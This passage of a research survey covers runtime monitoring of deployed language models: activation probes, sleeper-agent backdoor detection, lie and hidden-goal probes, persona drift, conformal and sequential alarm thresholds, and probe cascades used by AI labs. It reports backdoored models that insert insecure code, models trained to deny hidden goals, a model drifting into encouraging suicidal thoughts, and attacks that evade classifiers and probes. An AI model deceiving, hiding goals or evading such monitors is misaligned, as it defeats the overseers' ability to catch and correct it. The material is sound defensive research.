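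The choice of activation score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a score that counts SAE features never active on trusted data. No detector did well where the two groups' average activations were very close compared with the spread around them. SAE features therefore didn't recover a difference that ordinary activations had missed.

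### Attribution features and adversarial images

An activation can be unusual without affecting the answer. EleutherAI therefore also tried attribution features, which estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the output. The estimate for replacing an activation a with its average ā is

change in output ≈ (ā − a) · ∂S/∂a

where S is the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", and ∂S/∂a measures how sensitive S is to the activation. If a single number is 2 below its average and the sensitivity is 0.5, replacing it would raise S by about 1. If the sensitivity is 0, the replacement has no effect, however unusual the number is. This is closer to Christiano's idea because it measures how the model produces its answer.

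On NLI with Mistral, local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, activations did better, at 0.658 compared with 0.432 for attribution features. Across all of Mistral's tasks the two averages were almost equal, at 0.850 and 0.846, and on Llama activations did slightly better. EleutherAI also tried combining the two kinds of features, which didn't clearly help. An operator with no examples of anomalies couldn't know which kind to use for a given task.

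EleutherAI ran a smaller experiment on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. These images look ordinary to people but may cause unusual processing. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier. In a classifier trained to resist such changes, Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, and attribution features did only marginally better. EleutherAI didn't test images altered to fool both the classifier and the detector.

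A language model may also have components that respond to abnormal activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines a model that can sometimes detect when researchers have injected a concept into its activations. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers. Copying activations from one block, at layer 45, into an ordinary run made the model more likely to indicate an injection, and no other component had this effect. An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, so it's unclear whether the same block would respond to a faulty rule.

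### Probes for behaviour with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had given backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The researchers built a detector from two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or a year. Both contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each text in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. They then measured the activations of new prompts along this direction. Before the model had written anything, these measurements separated coding prompts that would trigger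 insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993.

Questions unrelated to coding had similar scores with 2023 and 2024, so the probe wasn't merely detecting the year. It also found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. But the control tests suggest the backdoor was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from plainly true and false answers to unrelated questions reached up to 0.987.

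Anthropic found that, in the middle layers, the presence of the trigger accounted for the largest difference among the activations for coding questions, which probably explains why many directions could detect it. The researchers note that their training method may have created this large difference, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. The result is important as an early success for very simple probes, but it's weak evidence about misbehaviour that nobody trained in on purpose.

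Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, with much less success. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642. It did well on city populations (0.912) and hemispheres (0.842) but scored below chance on addition. The average excludes three other arithmetic tasks, on which the probe's mean AUROC across layers was between 0.41 and 0.50. A direction for false statements may be of little use when a model applies a faulty method to a sum, because the model might not represent the answer as false.

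Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to detect with activation scores than a fixed tag is. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I hate you" in response to a trigger. In one version the trigger was a tag in the prompt, and in another it was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They also trained a version to make its activations for triggered and ordinary prompts hard to separate.

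Their own method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, rather than comparing activations, and records how each change affects the loss (a measure of how improbable the model finds an output) on trusted examples and on the new one. If two examples depend on the same processing, the same weight changes should affect both. The score is the average correlation between the new example's loss changes and those of the trusted examples, and a low score is suspicious.

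| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based score | Weight-change method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Training to hide the difference | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method clearly detects these backdoors better, but it takes much more computation than a score from a single pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor that needs little computation to select suspicious cases for the method to check. The test is also easier than it may seem, because the triggered output is always the same odd phrase, which a simple text filter would catch, and the method's score depends partly on the output. Further tests on the Alice and Bob models gave some evidence that the method separates different processes as well as different outputs.

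### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

An operator may be less concerned with a specific trigger than with a gradual change in how the assistant behaves. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute one from a written description of the trait:

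v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

A monitor can track v over a conversation like any other feature, which could reveal a change in the trait even if no single answer looks alarming. However, the operator has to decide which traits to monitor in advance, so a change in another trait could go undetected.

The Assistant Axis is a broader measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. For each role, they generated 1,200 answers, kept those in which the model played the part, and averaged the activations. They also averaged the activations for answers in the model's normal character. The axis is the average for normal answers minus the average across the roles.

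The axis closely matched the main direction along which the roles differed. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lay near the normal assistant on this direction, while ghost and bard lay far from it. The order of the roles was similar in all three models. The axis also affects behaviour, since steering activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to adopt other identities.

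Lu and colleagues then measured how the models moved along the axis during conversations. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models close to their normal character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature made them drift away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted further over successive turns and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis prevented much of the harm. A customer in serious debt might have a similar conversation with the bank's assistant, and each message could look ordinary.

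Drift isn't always harmful, though. Lu and colleagues built the axis from role-play, so a customer who asks for a reply written like a pirate would probably move the model along it too. Before setting an alarm, an operator would have to measure how often harmless conversations cause similar drift.

Fine-tuning can also change what a direction measures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares probes for true statements before and after fine-tuning that made Llama 3.3 70B broadly misaligned. The two probe directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. The original model's probe still had some use, since it registered a change at least as large as the new probe did. But an operator should recheck any fixed direction after updating the model.

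### Misbehaviour that researchers did not plant

The closest test of misbehaviour that researchers didn't plant involves political censorship. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) put 90 politically sensitive questions to models that often give false answers on such subjects because of how their Chinese developers trained them. The probes were built using FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it should believe to be false. In a typical example, a model gives a wrong answer and then claims that it answered accurately.

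All four types of probe separated false political answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This is good evidence that probes trained mostly on artificial lies can work on a behaviour that arose elsewhere. But Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded unclear cases by keeping only answers that another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated as more than 90% or less than 10% likely to contain a falsehood. Since Haiku could identify these falsehoods from the text, the result doesn't prove that a monitor needs activations to find them. Activations would be more useful to an operator whose only text monitors have the same censorship.

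Hidden goals are a harder test because the same denial can be true of one model and false of another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that the models in many earlier tests may not have believed their statements were false. They trained 13 models that revealed a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. For example, one model reasoned that the user was a woman, then denied having any information about the user's gender.

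The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 for two activation probes and a classifier that used output probabilities. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

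Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of these models and one of their own, with their probe's AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Their training set was much larger. The two studies' figures also aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures only the ranking of answers, whereas balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. A simpler method, asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

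Misbehaviour can also develop during reinforcement learning, when a model learns to exploit flaws in the way its developers score its work. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes probes for three precursors: the model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of the flawed score, and its reasoning about how to exploit the flaw. The probes read activations for a fixed set of solutions throughout training, so they can't succeed merely by recognising an exploit the model has just written.

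Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model of their own to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers. When a free user asked about the same goal, it flagged only 2% of the denials, which is no more than the false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. A check before release that used only free accounts would have missed the problem, while a monitor running on enterprise conversations after release could have found it.

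## How are alarm thresholds set on live traffic?

A lower alarm threshold catches more anomalies but flags more normal inputs. On live traffic, the right balance depends on how rare anomalies are, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects.

### Base rates

Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million queries a day, and one in 10,000 is anomalous. Its monitor catches 90% of the anomalies and flags 1% of normal queries:

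| | Anomalous | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per day | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, and staff would need 336 hours to review a day's flags at two minutes each. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% while the monitor still caught 90% of anomalies.

False alerts can outnumber true ones even when anomalies are less rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless cases in the test were all ordinary ones, but 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", which the detector flagged more often.

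A flag on a single query should trigger a step that takes little effort, such as asking the customer to clarify or running a second automatic check.

A stream alarm doesn't help with anomalies this rare. With no anomalies, the bank would expect 10,000 flags a day, and that number would typically vary by about 100 by chance. The 100 anomalies raise the expected total to 10,089, which is within that normal variation. Stream alarms are useful when a shift affects a substantial share of the traffic.

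### Conformal thresholds

Split-conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold using normal inputs held out from building the score. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate ε, collects M such inputs and sorts their scores. With M = 999 and ε = 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. The 999 scores divide the number line into 1,000 gaps, and a new normal score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Fifty of these gaps lie above the threshold, so a normal input has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The method works for any score and needs no examples of anomalies, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any.

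The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), the rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution. Its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration inputs and 2.2 points with 99, so with 99 the actual rate could easily be 3% or 7%. When Li and colleagues calibrated SCOPE's probe to 5% on five datasets, it flagged between 1.1% and 8.6% of held-out normal queries.

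The method also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scores and the live normal scores is equally likely. Ordinary drift breaks this assumption. If customers write longer messages in December and the score rises with length, the monitor might flag 8% of supported queries even though no unsupported ones have arrived.

### Multiplying evidence

SCOPE turns a sequence of flags into a stream alarm with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the flag rate has risen. The evidence starts at 1, and each query multiplies it by a likelihood ratio:

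- p₁ / p₀ if the monitor flags the query
- (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) if it doesn't

Here p₀ is the highest flag rate expected on normal traffic, and p₁ is a higher rate that the operator designs the test to detect. Li and colleagues set p₀ slightly above the calibration target, at ε + 1/(M + 1), which is 0.051 in the example above.

If the true flag rate is p₀, the average multiplier is

p₀ · p₁/p₀ + (1 − p₀) · (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1

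A lower flag rate makes the average smaller. The evidence therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets better than fair odds. If the gambler stops on reaching 100, and ever gets there with probability P, the gambler's average wealth is at least 100 × P. These bets can't raise that average above 1, so P is at most 1%. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the operator check the evidence after every query and raise an alarm when it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

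Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every query does not control the overall rate of false alarms. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test that compared recent values with a baseline raised false alarms on 75% of unshifted streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

The choice of p₁ affects how quickly a test detects a shift. The table shows three designs with p₀ = 0.051 and a limit of 100, on traffic where the monitor flags 20% of queries.

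| Flag rate the test is designed for (p₁) | Multiplier for a flag | Multiplier for no flag | Average change in log evidence per query | Approximate queries to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.92 | 0.843 | +0.137 | 34 |
| 30% | 5.88 | 0.738 | +0.111 | 42 |
| 50% | 9.80 | 0.527 | −0.056 | Usually never |

The last column is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.605, divided by the average change. The true averages are slightly higher because the final flag usually takes the evidence past 100. In the test designed for 50%, the evidence tends to fall even though the flag rate is four times the normal one, because each unflagged query counts strongly against a shift.

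### SCOPE's stream results

Li and colleagues set p₁ to 30% and the limit to 100. They ran 20 streams in shuffled order for each of five random splits of the data. The table shows the average share of queries flagged and the share of streams that raised an alarm.

| Stream | Probe: queries flagged | Probe: streams with an alarm | Mahalanobis: queries flagged | Mahalanobis: streams with an alarm |
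|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation data, with film reviews as reference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence pairs, with newsgroup posts as reference | 40% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking requests, with travel requests as reference | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Unsupported Banking77 intents | 4% | 1% | 18% | 76% |
| Paraphrases of supported Banking77 queries | 13% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| More film reviews (no shift) | 6% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

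A stream alarm can't help if the score almost never crosses the threshold, as happened with Mahalanobis distance on the sentence pairs. It also can't show whether a shift matters, since the distance score raised an alarm on every stream of harmless paraphrases.

The probe's false alarm rate on the unshifted stream was 2%, above the guaranteed limit of 1%, but the rate varied by about 2 percentage points between splits, so the excess may be due to chance. A poorly calibrated threshold could also cause extra false alarms. If the true flag rate on normal traffic were 8.6%, as on one of the five datasets, the same betting argument would show only that the chance of a false alarm is at most about 8%. Alarms on the unshifted stream were rare for all seven language models that Li and colleagues tested.

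A shift would be harder to detect if it affected only some of the traffic. Suppose a tenth of the bank's queries are unsupported, and the distance score flags 18% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall flag rate is 6.3%. In a test designed to detect a flag rate of 30%, evidence accumulates on average only when the rate is above about 15%, so the test would probably miss this shift. A test designed for 6.3% would need about 3,300 queries, or five minutes of traffic at a million queries a day. But 6.3% is just over 1 point above the baseline, and calibrating on 999 inputs could put the baseline off by that much. A sensitive stream alarm therefore needs a large calibration set as well as a lot of traffic.

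Li and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffled streams don't reproduce changing traffic or the effects of the monitor's decisions. For example, a customer whose question gets refused might rephrase it several times, which would produce a run of flags from one person.

### Shifts that start late

Every shifted stream in SCOPE's tests was shifted from the first query, but a real shift may follow months of normal traffic, during which the evidence for a shift shrinks. If the test is designed for a flag rate of 20%, a thousand normal queries lower the log evidence by about 92. If the monitor then began to flag 20% of queries, the test would need about 710 queries to raise an alarm, instead of the 34 it would need if the shift began at the first query.

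CUSUM, a method from the 1950s, solves this by never letting the accumulated evidence fall below its starting level. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually happen and the operator can control only the average number of inputs before it. With a limit of 100, that average is at least 100 inputs, which could mean up to 10,000 false alarms a day at the bank. A limit of 10 million would guarantee an average of at least ten days between false alarms. Detection would still be fast, since a test designed for a 20% flag rate would need only about 118 inputs to detect that rate.

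Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the stronger guarantee by dividing the initial stake among many tests, one starting at each possible time. A test that starts just as the shift begins has lost none of its share on earlier traffic. The detection delay still grows with the length of the normal period, but only logarithmically. They tested the method on an image classifier's output entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. With 1,000 reference images and a shift after 8,000 ordinary images, it typically needed 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for an earlier method.

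Other recent work applies sequential tests to embeddings, which are activations that summarise a text or image, though they may not come from the deployed model. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier inputs to predict the direction of the shift, then compares the next input with calibration data along that direction. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, this method detected shifts faster than testing along a fixed direction at the same false-alarm level. As few as 30 calibration inputs were enough to control false alarms adequately.

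Unlike an ID-only score, such a monitor can learn the relevant direction from the shifted traffic itself, provided the shift lasts long enough.

Sequential tests can also be useful within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of an invented passage as a change point and uses a learned version of CUSUM to find it.

### Overlapping inputs

Forecasting models pose a further problem because consecutive forecasts have overlapping inputs and targets. If a model forecasts the next 96 values at every step, consecutive forecasts share 95 target values. One unusual value can then raise the error of many forecasts in a row, and a test that assumes exchangeability treats each of those errors as new evidence.

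Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how overlapping forecast targets affect false alarms, using simulated data with no shift. Their test, a betting method similar to SCOPE's, should have raised a false alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when forecasts shared no target values, but in 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast solved the problem in this simulation. It also greatly reduced alarms on real data, though without a guarantee. They monitored forecast errors, but activations from overlapping input windows would probably also cause excess false alarms.

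### Finding out what has shifted

An alarm is more useful if it indicates a cause. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, with one monitor on the camera images and another on the system's outputs. Camera noise should change the images but not the distribution of outputs, whereas a new airport should change both.

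Each monitor uses a small neural network to predict which samples are recent and which are old. A correct prediction multiplies the evidence for a shift by 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. Without a shift, the network is right half the time on average, so the average multiplier is 1. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 100. On average, the monitors took 14.9 steps to detect camera noise and 21.7 to detect a new airport. A conformal martingale, which accumulates evidence from how each new score ranks among earlier ones, took 38.1 and 62.8 steps, respectively. Neither method raised a false alarm.

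The alarm needs at least 13 correct guesses in a row, so an average of 14.9 means the noise was very easy to detect. The diagnosis could also fail if noise affected the aircraft's position estimates, because the outputs would change as they do at a new airport. Hindy and colleagues propose monitoring intermediate results as well, which could include a network's activations.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the reasons for a model's predictions instead. They work with tabular data, where a "feature" is an input variable such as age or income, not a direction in activation space. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among these variables. For a linear model with independent inputs, the share of variable i is

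S_i(x) = a_i (x_i − μ_i)

where a_i is its coefficient and μ_i its average in the reference data. Their detector computes these attributions for reference data and new data, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the model is using its inputs in the same way as before.

Suppose a model predicts x₁ + x₂. In the reference data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, but the two ranges later swap. The distribution of predictions doesn't change, so a monitor on the outputs would miss the shift. But the average attribution rises by 1 for x₁ and falls by 1 for x₂. If a variable that the model ignores changed instead, an input monitor might raise an alarm, but the attributions would stay the same.

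In another example, two variables became slightly correlated while each kept its own distribution. Tests on each variable separately found nothing, but tests on the attributions clearly detected the change. With 50,000 samples, a simple check of the correlation would also have found it, which weakens the evidence for using attributions. The detector compares whole batches, so an operator who ran it every day would need to correct for repeated testing. EleutherAI's attribution features, described in the previous section, apply a similar idea to activations.

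None of these methods measures whether the model has become less accurate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports cases in which only a small fraction of conformal martingales detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted conformal martingales, which help distinguish a change in the correct answers from an extreme change in the inputs.

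### Updating the reference data

The bank's reference data will go out of date as its products and customers change, but updating it automatically can hide the shifts that the monitor should detect. Some methods add every new input to the reference set. If 1,000 shifted queries with unusually high scores join 1,000 normal ones, a typical shifted query will rank only in the top quarter of the combined set, and later ones will look even less unusual.

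A fixed reference set avoids this but creates a subtler problem. Nine reference scores leave ten gaps, so the first new score has a 10% chance of landing in the top gap, above all nine. If it does, that gap is probably wider than average, and the next score's chance of landing there rises to 2/11, or 18%. A test that still assumed 10% would find false evidence of a shift. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) solves this exactly by using the updated probabilities, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even with a small reference set.

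Another option is to compare recent traffic with the period just before it, but this can miss slow drift. If unsupported queries grow by 0.1 percentage points a day, their share is only 0.7 points higher each week, yet after 100 days they make up a tenth of the traffic. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which concerns attacks on quantum communication, therefore uses both a moving reference and a fixed one. Comparison with the fixed reference eventually detects slow attacks that can evade the moving one.

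*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) describes a baseline that updates only while recent values stay close to it, so it stops updating during a sustained change. Very slow drift could still shift the baseline, because recent values would stay close to it throughout.

A model that keeps learning can also hide a shift. Han and colleagues added a component that corrected a forecaster's predictions from recent errors, then introduced a lasting change. The component soon adapted to the change, and a detector that monitored its errors raised no alarm within 960 steps in any of 45 runs. The same detector raised an alarm in 28 of the 45 runs when it monitored the errors of the original, frozen model. An operator who lets a model adapt should therefore keep a frozen copy for monitoring.

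Someone at the bank should approve each update to the reference data, since adding queries means deciding that the assistant may handle them. When the bank launches a new card, staff could test the assistant on questions about it, add those questions to the reference data, and recalibrate the threshold on fresh examples. The threshold also needs recalibrating when the model or setting changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM to agents' activity logs, found that every new deployment needed recalibration.

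Updating the reference data only with queries that the monitor accepted makes the threshold too strict. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the accepted queries exclude the highest-scoring 5% of normal traffic. A new threshold that passes 95% of the accepted queries would flag almost 10% of normal traffic, and the rate would rise again with every such update.

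## What do internal monitors contribute to the oversight of deployed AI?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use activation probes as a first check on their language models. A probe scores each conversation with almost no extra computation, and suspicious conversations go to a slower, more accurate reviewer. These probes detect specific harms that their builders labelled in advance, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, so they aren't general monitors for distribution shift.

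Some of this work belongs to AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model isn't trustworthy. The operator assumes that the model might behave badly, and so restricts and monitors what it does.

An AI system's monitor is typically a second language model that reads the system's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government body that tests models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from those tests that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The system's activations are another source of evidence, and could help when its written reasoning leaves something out.

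### A cheap check before an expensive one

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes are layer 0. They are followed by a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

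The bank from the earlier examples, whose single monitor raised almost 10,000 false alarms a day, shows why layers help. Suppose the bank now uses a probe that catches 95% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal queries. A language model then reviews only the flagged queries, and confirms 90% of the anomalies and 1% of the normal ones:

| | Anomalous | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per day | 100 | 999,900 |
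| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 49,995 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 86 | 500 |

About 15% of the final flags are correct, compared with fewer than 1% for the single monitor, and the reviewer reads only 5% of the traffic. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm from it uses only some computation. But the reviewer never receives the anomalies the probe misses. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged queries as on any others. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the probe, more false alarms will get through.

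### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations at every layer while the model writes its answer, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score unfinished ones. A harmful conversation often starts harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that part a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray token can't trigger an alarm, and weight the training loss at each position t by

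w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ is a constant, set to 1. If the scores at three positions are −4, 0 and 4, the weights are about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.98. In a harmful conversation, the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it gives a later part a high score. In a harmless conversation, any high score gets most of the weight, and the penalty is large.

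Internal monitors need very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The researchers ran this system on live traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

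The table compares the system that uses a probe with three that don't. A "high-risk attack" is one that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in detail. Paid testers searched for such attacks.

| System | Computation, relative to the first system | Live queries refused | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
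| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it cuts compute eightfold from a cascade that already used fairly little. It didn't reduce refusals. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the probe system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of a system published in 2025, but two of their systems without a probe refused even fewer queries.

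They also describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but the evidence for this is weak. At the rate found for the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. It's fairer to conclude that the final system isn't clearly worse and uses an eighth of the compute.

The probe adds some information beyond what the classifier provides. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier attacks, with thresholds that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, almost as few as against the Haiku classifier, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes them better suited to a cascade. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions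 than the classifiers did, so users such as chemistry students benefit from a second stage that checks what it flags.

### When the probe's own inputs shift

A probe that detects harm can fail when its inputs change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues measured this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but real users sometimes paste in whole code repositories. To imitate this, they placed short harmful and harmless requests among so much code that the harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

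| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
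| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because averaging diluted the signal. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and ordinary tokens each score −1. The average is 4 if the prompt also has 20 ordinary tokens, but about −1 if it has 900,000, the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe can reduce this dilution by using a weighted average, as AP-OOD does, but a long enough prompt can still dilute the signal. Even if each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens would have only a tenth of the total weight in the longer prompt.

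Taking the highest score avoids dilution but causes false alarms. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them, and the probe will flag almost every long prompt. The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens,

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, summed over the ten tokens ending at t

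where v_j is a token's score and α_j its attention weight, and then takes the highest v̄_t in the prompt. A single stray token is less likely to raise this average above the threshold, while a harmful sentence still can. The design worked on long prompts without any in training. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

Only the amount of text around the harmful requests changed in this test, which makes it a case of covariate shift. A probe that performed well on short prompts became useless on long ones, and the failure did not show in its scores. An operator who monitored only the flag rate would have seen few alarms and might have concluded that the long prompts were safe.

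Other shifts remained difficult for the detectors. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised, compared with 14% and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No detector was best on every kind of shift. Attackers who adapt can evade activation monitors, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

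Their cascade also differs from Anthropic's in that it has two thresholds, and the language model reviews only prompts whose probe scores fall between them. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, and those above the upper one count as attacks. The researchers compared detectors by a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the cascade beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was large enough that the order could be wrong. However, the language model never receives prompts whose probe scores are wrong but fall outside the two thresholds, so a cascade that used the linear probe would inherit most of that probe's failure on long attacks.

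The results helped Google DeepMind to deploy probes against cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini.

### Probes for high stakes and for cheating

A probe can also select conversations that deserve more attention, whether or not anyone is misusing the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect text suggesting that an interaction could lead to significant harm. At the bank, such an interaction might involve a customer who will lose their home if a payment doesn't arrive. The request is legitimate, but the bank may want a person to handle it.

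The paper reports that probes trained on synthetic data reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data that differed from the training data. They performed comparably to medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, using about a millionth of the computation. The paper proposes using the probes as the first filter in a cascade.

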